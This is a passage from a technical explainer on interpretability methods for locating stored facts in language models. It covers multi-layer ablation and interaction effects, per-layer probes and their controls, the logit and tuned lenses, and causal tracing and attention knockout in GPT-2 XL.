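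| Relationship | Experiment | Layer i alone | Layer j alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Ablation | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Redundant | Restoration | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cooperating | Ablation | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Cooperating | Restoration | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) models the same cases as logic gates, with redundancy as an OR gate and cooperation as an AND gate. Ablating one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and restoring one at a time does the reverse. So a positive interaction suggests redundancy in an ablation study and cooperation in a restoration study. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that restoring a whole window typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of its single-layer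 effects. This is consistent with cooperation but could have other causes.

The best-known example of redundancy comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads are largely responsible for copying the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 from an initial 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

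Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring components one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. Ablating either one alone has no effect, and the difference appears only once the main component is gone. This limits the counting argument for windows. Measuring each of 32 layers alone gives 32 numbers for 32 unknowns, but one unknown per layer is enough only if the layers don't interact.

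How much redundancy researchers find also depends on how they ablate. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the same heads but replaced their outputs with activations from a prompt about other names. A backup head should have a larger effect when the main heads are ablated. In this experiment, three of the backup heads had about the same effect either way, while the effect of another rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

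Ablating a set of heads can have a smaller effect than ablating only some of them. In experiments by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the model's preference for the right name fell by 4.75 when they ablated the 26 heads in the known mechanism, but by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads in the model. The other 118 heads help while the mechanism is intact, but push toward the wrong name once it is ablated. Anyone who assumes that a wide range has at least as large an effect as each narrower range inside it could rule out the correct location.

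With more than two layers, the list of possible interactions grows quickly. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of a set is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more:

$$c(S) = \sum_{i \in S} c(\{i\}) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

A model with 32 layers has about 4.3 billion interaction terms, one for each subset of layers, and 496 of them involve just two layers. Measuring only those pairs can miss redundant copies of a fact. If three layers each hold a copy and any one copy is enough to recall the fact, ablating any two of the layers has no effect, so every pairwise interaction is zero and only the three-way term is nonzero.

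In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete measurement so far of how badly the additive model fails for whole layers. They divided four models into groups of two layers (with a single layer left over where needed), removed every possible combination of up to four or six groups, and measured the increase in loss, the model's average penalty for poor next-token predictions. They then calculated how far the joint increase was from the sum of the individual increases, as a share of the total. The gap was 7% to 21% for two groups, depending on the model, and 22% to 50% for the largest number of groups tested.

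Most layers showed the positive interactions that redundancy would produce, and these were strongest between neighbours. They faded over a typical distance of 3 to 6 layers and were close to zero beyond about 10. The additive model therefore works worst for neighbouring layers, which are the ones that make up a window. But windows of moderate width should capture many of the interactions that matter. The study measured general text prediction, so copies of a single fact could be further apart. Hochman and colleagues found that many facts had a second, deeper set of layers that could supply the answer, which suggests that some copies are.

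A few groups, usually the earliest, had negative interactions with each other. This doesn't necessarily mean that they cooperate, because removing one already ruins the model and removing another can't do much more damage.

The choice of score can also create apparent interactions. In GPT-2 Medium, *No Free Swap* (2026) found that removing layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, layer 15 by 5.4% and layer 13 by 6.5%. Removing all three raised it by 22.3%, more than the 17% total of the single effects. Part of this gap arises because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so effects that add up in the loss multiply in the perplexity. Compounding the three increases gives 18%, which leaves a real gap of about 4 percentage points.

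Scores from keeping only one range of layers are even less suitable for adding together than scores from removing one. *Grad Detect* (2026) tests a detector that uses gradients from a model's layers to predict whether the model's answer to a trivia question is correct. With gradients from only the first five layers, the detector kept 96–97% of its full accuracy, and with only the last five it kept 98–99%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of one total. Guessing would account for some of the accuracy, and much of the useful information is probably available at both ends of the stack.

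Interactions between layers could also vary with depth. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured how pairs of attention heads share information. It found that synergy, meaning information available only from the two heads together, dominates in the middle layers, while redundancy dominates in the early and late ones. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ablating the synergistic heads does disproportionate damage to complex tasks. If whole layers followed the same pattern, single-layer ablation would overstate the importance of the middle layers and understate that of the early and late ones.

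But Su and colleagues found redundancy-like interactions among most layers, including those in the middle, and the opposite among some of the earliest. This may not contradict the earlier results, because sharing information between heads is different from compensating for missing layers. Still, the assumption that the middle layers are synergistic is not a sound basis for correcting a layer profile.

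Smaller interventions can make effects more nearly additive. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer together. A small change may also leave part of the mechanism untouched, though. When they only swapped the names in the GPT-2 prompts, interactions nearly vanished, but so did the measured importance of several heads that detect a repeated name.

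### Agreement between neighbouring windows

Neighbouring windows contain mostly the same layers, so a run of windows that all show an effect should not be counted as repeated confirmation. In the example with effects at layers 10 and 14, just two layers produce an effect in nine windows in a row. If layer effects were unrelated random numbers with equal variance, the effects of two windows of width $w$ whose starts are $k$ layers apart would have a correlation of $1 - k/w$ (and zero once the windows no longer overlap). For neighbouring windows of width 5, the correlation would be 0.8. Only six windows of that width fit into 32 layers without overlapping.

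This also means that noise can look like structure. A moving window turns unrelated random effects into smooth peaks about as wide as the window, and one of those peaks will be the highest. A smooth profile is therefore no evidence that the underlying effects vary smoothly from layer to layer.

Overlapping windows are also usually measured on the same prompts. If a few unusual prompts exaggerate the effect of layer 10, they raise the measured effect of every window that contains it. Niu and colleagues had a similar problem because several of their questions came from the same chart, so they resampled whole charts when calculating error bars.

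Repeating the analysis with a different window width is a useful check, though not independent evidence. Niu and colleagues found that wider windows generally produced larger effects, but the effect of the chart's legend still faded at earlier layers than the effects of bar height and axis scale. A claim about order that holds when the width changes deserves more trust than a claim about the exact layer where an effect peaks.

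### Choosing the ranges

The first step is to choose a score on which unrelated effects add up and that has room to fall further. Loss or a difference in logits (the model's outputs before softmax) is therefore better than perplexity or probability.

It makes sense to measure single layers first and use windows only when the single-layer effects are small, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) followed this order. Its single-layer results were marginal, so the researchers moved to blocks of two layers by two token positions, and stopped there because larger blocks might inflate the effects in the plot. This approach can miss hidden copies of the knowledge, because a large effect at one layer doesn't rule out copies elsewhere.

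For a 32-layer model, a reasonable design that also looks for such copies is:

| Layers to ablate together | Measurements | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer alone | 32 | Effects with every other layer intact |
| Each cell of four layers: 0–3, 4–7, … 28–31 | 8 | Interactions inside a cell |
| Every pair of cells | 28 | Interactions between cells, near or far |
| The whole stack | 1 | The most that the score can show |

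Seven of the 28 pairs are neighbouring cells, which form overlapping windows of width 8 and stride 4. By the rule at the start of this section, these windows cover any two layers up to four apart, the distances over which Su and colleagues saw most of the interaction. The other 21 pairs cover copies that are further apart. The whole design takes 69 measurements, compared with 496 for testing every pair of single layers or 528 for scanning every contiguous block. It would still miss three copies in three separate cells.

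In the example with copies of "Paris" in layers 15 and 16, testing any of the 32 layers or eight cells alone would show no effect. Testing cells 12–15 and 16–19 together would show the full loss. Testing the 16 pairs made of one layer from each cell would then identify layers 15 and 16.

If the components are attention heads, there are usually too many pairs to test. Gong and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer tests when the researcher already knows the main heads. They measure the effect of every other head with the main heads present and again with them removed, and look for heads whose effect grows. The method scored 0.94 at identifying the GPT-2 backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The method would not help with the copies of "Paris", because neither layer stands out as the main one.

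Another option is to ablate random sets of layers and estimate each layer's effect by regression. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) did this with thousands of small components in image classifiers, removing 5% or 10% of them at a time. Random sets can detect repeating patterns that fixed windows miss, and the regression assigns some effect to redundant components because both copies are sometimes removed together. The additive estimates predicted the effects of new sets well. This may not carry over to layers, since a transformer has only a few dozen and removing three at once disrupts the model much more than removing a few filters.

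Shah and colleagues' test on new sets is useful with any design. After estimating the effects, a researcher can predict the effects of ranges left out of the estimates, such as layers 2–5 and 6–9, and then measure them. They judged their predictions by correlation, but correlation would be perfect even if every prediction were half the true size, so the average error matters too.

Removing eight layers does damage wherever they are, so the effect of removing a range also needs a fair comparison. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares ablating a group of heads with ablating random groups of the same size, including some with the same number of heads in each layer. Researchers can likewise compare a layer range with other ranges of the same width, and test unrelated facts to see how much of the loss is specific to the fact in question. If they pick a range because it had the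 largest effect, they should measure the size of that effect on new prompts. Niu and colleagues chose their layers on 100 questions and measured the effects on 400 others, with no chart in both sets.

The final claim can name individual layers only if the single-layer effects in a cell add up to the effect of the whole cell. Otherwise, the claim should be about the cell as a whole, and if two cells are redundant, it has to mention both.

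A report should give the first and last layer of every range, the layer numbering convention, the window width and stride, and the type of intervention. Plots of windows should be labelled to show whether the horizontal axis marks the start or the centre, since the centre of an eight-layer window falls between two layers. The report should also say whether the software shortens windows at the ends of the stack, which can make the effects there look smaller. It should list the sum of the effects of the parts next to each joint effect. If several answers fit the data, as in the three-range example, it should give the possible values for each cell, which in that example are 0 to 20 for A, 10 to 30 for B, 20 to 40 for C and 0 to 20 for D.

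## Reading information out of each layer

Researchers can damage part of a model and measure what it loses, or they can leave the model intact, record its vectors at each layer, and test what information can be read from them. For example, they can train a probe on each layer's vectors or convert the vectors into words with the model's own output matrix. Both methods take little compute and give a curve across all the layers, but the layer where information is easiest to read may have had no part in storing it.

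### Training a probe at every layer

Suppose a researcher wants to find the depth at which a landmark's country becomes readable in a 32-layer model. The steps are:

1. Collect several hundred landmarks whose country the model names correctly, and put them into the same few sentence frames.
2. Run each sentence through the model once, and save the vector at the landmark's last token after the embedding and after every layer.
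3. Split the landmarks into a training set and a test set. All sentences about the Eiffel Tower must go into the same set, or the probe can simply memorize that this landmark goes with France.
4. Train a separate probe on each layer's vectors, with the same settings throughout.
5. Plot the accuracy on the test landmarks against the layer number, and add a line for always guessing the most common country.

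The usual probe is linear, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$ and picks the class with the highest score. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used a version with an exact solution:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The rows of $X$ are the training vectors, each row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column of the right answer and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, the probe could fit any labels on its training set, even random ones, because each vector has thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred landmarks.

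The researcher also has to choose where inside the layer to read. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared several places in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. The residual stream after a layer, which most studies read, was never the best choice. Vectors from a normalization step inside intermediate layers beat the output of the last layer in every model.

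### Choosing a control

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. The table shows the paper's results for ELMo, a language model older than BERT.

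| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The neural network is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but it can memorize almost anything. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Probes on layer 1 are more accurate but less selective than probes on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which would help a probe memorize.

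That explanation points to a weakness in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random labels, although other tests had rated it as highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing in the vectors for a probe to use. A probe can memorize random labels more easily when the vectors identify the word. Selectivity can therefore rise with depth just because the vectors in higher layers carry less information about which word they represent.

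Li and Subramani found a related problem when they probed 25 models for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and for its inflection, such as past tense. In English, the probes identified inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy in nearly all layers, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. The base form was easy to read in early layers and harder in later ones, but its selectivity was close to zero in every layer. They attribute this to surface correlations. I think it is also because spelling nearly determines a word's base form, so probes could rely on memorizing words almost as much in the real task as in the control.

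The landmark probe should be compared with a classifier that sees only the words of each name, because the probe could exploit names such as "Château de Chambord" and "Schloss Neuschwanstein", whose language hints at the country. Random labels are the wrong control here. The probe never sees the test landmarks in training, so it can't memorize their labels and would score at chance. Shuffling the countries among the landmarks is also useful for estimating the score expected by luck. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for each task and averaged the results.

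A more recent example shows how a control can test for one particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. The probes' AUROC exceeds the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

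### When the curve falls

When the curve falls, the model may have discarded the information or only changed its form. A researcher can check this by training a probe on one layer and testing it on another.

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, used probes to read word order from the layers of a Greek version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested pairs of Greek sentences that contain the same words in a different order. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell toward chance near the top. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on early layers. When they trained a separate probe on each layer, the weights changed sign around layer 22. They conclude that late layers recode word order instead of losing it.

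The late-layer probe labeled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as subject-first. This is their most striking figure, but it is weak evidence of recoding because the probe gave 98.0% of the subject-first sentences the same label. The below-chance AUROC is better evidence because it means the probe tended to rank the sentences in reverse. But the late layers contained little readable signal to train on, so I think recoding is likely but not established.

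A drop in readability in late layers can also depend on what the model is about to output. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) probed Llama models for an element's group in the periodic table. The group stayed fairly readable in late layers when it was the next word, but readability dropped sharply when the prompt was a question whose answer might start with "The".

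### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the last two steps of the model, normalization and multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and applies them to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x^{(\ell)})\,W_U$$

The final vector is $x^{(\ell)}$ plus everything that later layers add, so the lens amounts to setting those additions to zero. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a researcher would read the top-ranked word at "in" after each layer and note when "Paris" appears.

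The lens often reveals little in early layers, even when a probe can read a lot of information from them. One reason is that the lens can only show words the vector already points toward, and a vector that identifies the Eiffel Tower may not point toward "Paris" yet. Lei and Cooper found that linear probes could read numerical facts about chemical elements well from intermediate layers. But for the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is" in Llama 3 8B, "12" entered the lens's top 50 words only in much later layers.

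*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives two more reasons. What later layers add may be far from zero on average, so leaving it out gives the final step an input unlike those it normally receives. The directions that represent a feature also drift with depth, so the unembedding matrix can decode an early vector incorrectly. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

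The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(x^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell x^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct answer, the lens is unlikely to learn facts that aren't stored in the model. The lens recovered sensible predictions from the early layers of GPT-Neo.

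But this training also rewards the lens for predicting what later layers will do. If some early feature usually leads to "Paris" ten layers later, the matrix can learn to map that feature directly to "Paris". An early reading under the tuned lens therefore shows that the final answer is predictable from that vector, but not that the model has already worked it out. If the logit lens finds nothing in an early layer, that is equally weak evidence that nothing is there.

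### The BERT pipeline and larger models

In the best-known layer-wise probing result, Tenney and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT's layers analyze language in roughly the same order as a traditional text-processing pipeline: parts of speech, then sentence structure, then semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across almost all of them.

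The order holds on average but can fail for a single sentence. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labeled Toronto as a place, and switched to an organization, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues warned that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it. According to *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), this line of work has since largely fallen out of use because its methods could not disentangle their results.

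*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) tested the hierarchy on newer models. Bogdan trained classifiers on short texts of increasing complexity to tell whether a single object is edible ("An apple"), whether a pair is related ("A church and organ") and whether an analogy is valid ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken"). In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, single objects were most readable in layers 2 to 7, pairs in layers 8 to 12 and analogies in layers 10 to 15. That fits the hierarchy, although the last two ranges overlap.

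In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, pairs and analogies each had two peaks, at layers 12 to 16 and layers 25 to 33, with a dip in between. A centre of gravity could easily land in that dip. The second peak, at 31–41% of the model's depth, matches the smaller model's peak for pairs, at 29–43%. The first peak has no counterpart in the smaller model. The datasets were small, with 60 word pairs and 50 analogies, but the double peak appeared in all four of the experiments on pairs and analogies.

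Bogdan also added about 100 words of filler after each short text and read the vector at the last word of the filler. The same information was then most readable in deeper layers. A claim such as "pairs are at layer 10" is therefore incomplete without the token position.

### Reading one third of the stack at a time

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) compares whole ranges of layers using a detector that picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from a model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights frozen, processes the question with each candidate answer in turn, and the detector picks the candidate it scores highest.

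The researchers trained the detector on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They tested it on eight reasoning benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge, and on four factual benchmarks not used in training. In three of the factual benchmarks, each wrong option is a correct sentence with one fact changed. The fourth asks whether evidence supports a claim.

One part of the detector always tracks how the vectors change from layer to layer through the whole stack. Two other parts read the vectors themselves at chosen layers, and the experiment varied only which layers those were. Each third of the stack contributed six layers.

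| Layers that the two parts read | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Factual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Six from the early third (0–10) | 63.7 | 52.5 |
| Six from the middle third (11–21) | 75.6 | 61.3 |
| Six from the late third (22–31) | 69.5 | 57.3 |
| The detector's original six (8–28) | 72.6 | 60.3 |
| All 32 | 74.0 | 63.7 |

Guessing would score about 29% on the reasoning tests, and the part that tracks changes scores 63.1% on its own. Reading the early third of the layers as well adds only 0.6 points to that score, while reading the middle third adds 12.5 and reading the late third adds 6.4. Reading all 32 layers together adds 10.9 points, much less than the 19.5-point sum of the three separate gains.

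The researchers conclude that the gain comes from reading the middle of the network, not from carefully picking layers. They had chosen their original six before the experiment, based on published accounts of what different depths do, and they write that this evidence "settles a band and not a set of layers within it". The experiment supports no finer conclusion, because they tested only one set of six layers in each third and never moved the boundaries.

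They also suggest that factual tests draw on late layers that reasoning doesn't need, because the detector scored 2.4 points higher on those tests when it read all 32 layers than when it read only the middle third. I find this unconvincing, because the late third scored lower than the middle third on factual tests too. When the researchers trained linear classifiers on each factual test directly, the best of the six layers they tried was always 12 or 16. Most of the 2.4-point advantage comes from a single test of 236 questions, where the difference was 7.6 points, or about 18 questions. The detector also has more parameters when it reads all 32 layers, which could explain some of the advantage.

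### Saturation

Sometimes a probe scores almost perfectly at every layer, so comparing its scores across layers can't locate the information. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, probed the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B to distinguish between 200 reasoning prompts taken from math benchmarks and 200 factual questions. The AUROC was about 0.99 from the first layers and reached 1.00 in higher layers.

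This is probably because math problems and trivia questions use different words. A classifier given only word frequencies scored 0.991, about the same as the first layers. In an earlier version of the dataset, prompt length alone gave 0.994, and matching the lengths brought that down to 0.66. Nabi's control with shuffled labels scored 0.48, roughly chance. That control can show whether a probe is fitting noise, but it can't rule out that the probe relies on a real difference in wording.

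Picking the best layer is meaningless when the accuracy curve is saturated. Two ways of computing a separating direction both scored 399 out of 400 prompts at their best layers, which were layer 18 for one and layer 12 for the other. Nabi still argues that the model's vectors carry more than surface vocabulary, because they outperform the word-frequency classifier. But word frequencies ignore word order and formatting, so the gap could also come from those surface features.

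The best remedy is a task in which both classes contain the same words, like the Greek sentences or Bogdan's harder analogies, where he swapped only the last two items. Where that isn't possible, simple baselines can show which datasets to avoid. The thirds experiment left out two popular benchmarks because always choosing the shortest answer scored 88.8% on one and 95.9% on the other.

### From readable to stored

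Suppose the landmark probe passes all these checks. At layer 12 it correctly predicts the countries of landmarks that weren't in its training data, and a classifier given only the names can't. The probe can't have learned which countries those landmarks are in from its own training, so weights somewhere between the embedding and layer 12 must supply information about them. This may be enough for someone who only needs a working detector.

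But the result doesn't show which of those weights supply the information, because the residual stream carries earlier outputs to later layers. Probing each sublayer's output separately, as Bogdan did, excludes information that bypasses the sublayer through the stream. Even then, the sublayer may only be copying or re-encoding information from its input.

Being able to read information out of a layer does not show that the model uses it. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that probing for syntax fails to explain how well models do on targeted syntax tests. Finding out what the model relies on requires a causal test, such as restoring or blocking activations.

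A probe can also miss stored knowledge. In the invented model from the beginning, the backup copy of "Paris" in layer 11 does not affect the accuracy curve, because layer 11 adds nothing while layer 6 is working.

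## Restoring or blocking activations over a window of layers

The claim that the MLP sublayers of the middle layers store facts comes mainly from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The original evidence came from restoring ten layers at a time. Later experiments showed that the width of the window and how the researcher damages the prompt can determine whether a middle-layer peak appears.

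### Causal tracing in three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it works like this:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all the activations and the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel" and "Tower" before the first layer. The model loses most of the information about which landmark the prompt names, and "Paris" becomes much less likely.
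3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the noise again but overwrites one activation, such as the vector at "Tower" after layer 15, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The indirect effect of the restored activation is the probability it brings back. Dividing it by the total effect, which is all the probability that the noise took away, gives a fraction:

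$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} \qquad\qquad R = \frac{P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the probability of "Paris" is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points and $R$ is 0.5. An $R$ of 1 means full recovery. $R$ can also be negative, because restoring an activation can lower the probability of the right answer even further.

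Expressing an effect as a fraction of the total effect makes it easier to compare models that noise damages to different degrees, which is why *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the fraction. But it becomes unreliable when the total effect is small, and a model that doesn't know the fact has no effect to trace. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports tracing six Pythia models on a fact whose answer is "Seattle". Only the 12-billion-parameter model gave a usable result, because the smaller ones gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run.

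The same fraction can be computed with other scores. Niu and colleagues replaced each probability with a margin, the log probability of the right answer minus that of a specific wrong one. They scored the complete answer instead of only its first token, which matters when the answer is a multi-digit number.

### The ten-layer window in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completed correctly. They added noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings and ran each prompt with ten different noise samples. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations at two places in the model recovered much of that probability.

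| What they restored | Token position | Strongest layers | Average gain in points | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream vector | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | About 13 to 22 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt | About 28 to 37 | 8.0 | 43% |

The late attention effect is unsurprising, since the prediction comes from the last token. The early site was the new finding. Restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6 points, so the MLP sublayers seemed to account for most of the recovery at that site.

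The ten-layer window was necessary because restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect. An MLP output is only one term in the sum that makes up the residual stream, so restoring it leaves the noisy embedding in place. Restoring a residual stream vector removes all the noise at that position.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the MLPs mattered by restoring the vector at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector after one of the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring it after a higher layer worked about as well as it did without this constraint. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. This is stronger evidence for the role of the MLPs than the window plot, because it suggests that a clean early vector helps by giving the later MLPs a clean input.

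They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recognize the subject and add its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated information to the last token. They also conjectured that any of these MLPs could store a given fact equally well, so their original hypothesis was about a range of layers.

Papers differ on what to call that region. If the model's 48 layers are divided into equal thirds, the strongest single vector, at layer 15, falls in the last layer of the low range, and the best MLP window straddles the boundary between low and middle. Meng and colleagues describe the MLPs as middle-layer, Zhang and Nanda call them early-middle, and Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), who traced the same model in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, call them early.

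The best location for restoring activations probably also varies between facts, which the averages don't show. With the best MLP window picked separately for each prompt, the probability recovered to 23.6% on average, compared with 15.0% for the best fixed position and window, though picking the highest of many results inflates the first figure. In one example, restoring the vector at "Mitsubishi" helped the model recall where Mitsubishi Electric is based, but restoring the one at "Electric" did not.

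### Blocking attention over a window

Attention knockout blocks information instead of restoring it. The researcher runs the model on an undamaged prompt and stops one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity, which makes the weight exactly zero after the softmax. For instance, blocking the last token, "in", from attending to "Eiffel" and "Tower" in layers 20 to 28 shows whether the last position needs information from the subject in those layers.

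Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) developed this test in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They applied it to about 1,200 facts in each of two models, using windows of nine layers in GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and then use it to get the right attribute from the subject.

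They blocked several layers at a time because information that reaches the last position in one layer stays there, so blocking a single later layer can't remove it. They tried window widths from 1 to 21 and found the same order in almost every case. The exception was GPT-2 XL with a width of 1, where blocking the relation made no significant difference, probably because the model can collect it in several layers. As expected, wider windows did more damage.

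The size of the effect is less certain than the order. Blocking attention to the first token of a prompt worsens the predictions of GPT-style models whatever that token is, and in many prompts the subject comes first. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first token intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%.

Knockout shows when information moves, but not where the model stores it. To find what had built up the subject's vector before the transfer, the researchers set the MLP or attention outputs at the last subject token to zero for ten layers at a time. They then counted how many of the 50 words ranked highest for the vector at layer 40 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing early MLP outputs cut this count by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

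Geva and colleagues support the claim that MLPs add facts about the subject, but they place much of this in lower layers than Meng and colleagues did. They also found a role for attention weights. In 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output of at least one layer pointed to the final answer more strongly than to any other token, compared with 31% for MLP outputs. In about 30% of the attention outputs that did this, a head's own weights linked a subject token to the answer. This weakens the claim that attention only copies what the MLPs have stored.

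### Joint patching against the sum of single layers

A ten-layer window can produce a clear peak even if no single layer inside it has a clear effect. Zhang and Nanda measured how much the window contributes by restoring GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token. They compared the effect of restoring all the layers in a window together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The table gives the results for noise corruption, with probability as the score, as in the original study.

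| Window width | Joint peak divided by summed peak | Summed peak as a share of the joint peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | 1.40 | 71% |
| 5 layers | 1.75 | 57% |
| 10 layers | 1.59 | 63% |

Each ratio would be 1 under the additive model, but the single-layer results do not account for between 29% and 43% of the joint peak. The single-layer profile had only a weak peak, at layer 15, so someone who saw only that profile might not have proposed a middle-layer site.

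Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes. The first is that a wide patch stops corrupted information from flowing through the window. If a researcher restores only the MLP output of layer 15, the MLPs in layers 16 to 19 still receive noisy input and write corrupted outputs. Restoring the MLP outputs of all five layers replaces those too. The second is that the layers have a joint effect. For example, five layers might each add a little of the "Paris" direction, and a later attention head might copy it only once the total is large enough relative to the noise.

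If the layers work together, the window is the right unit for a claim about location. If the wide patch mostly keeps corruption out, some of its layers may contribute nothing to recalling the fact. The ratios alone can't distinguish between these two explanations. One test would be to restore layer 15 and replace its neighbours' outputs with their averages over many unrelated prompts, which removes the corruption without supplying the fact. If most of the joint effect remained, keeping corruption out would be the better explanation.

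The probability scale can also add to the excess. Suppose the answer's probability starts at 8.5% and each of five layers raises its log-odds by 0.2. Each layer alone adds about 1.7 percentage points, which sums to 8.5 points, but all five together add 11.7. The ratio is 1.38 even though the layers don't interact on the log-odds scale. This can't be the whole explanation, because the joint peaks were typically higher with logit differences too.

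Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers because a window can exaggerate a weak effect. The GPT-2 XL peak, although plotted at layer 17, supports a claim only about layers 13 to 22 as a group.

### Noise or a similar subject

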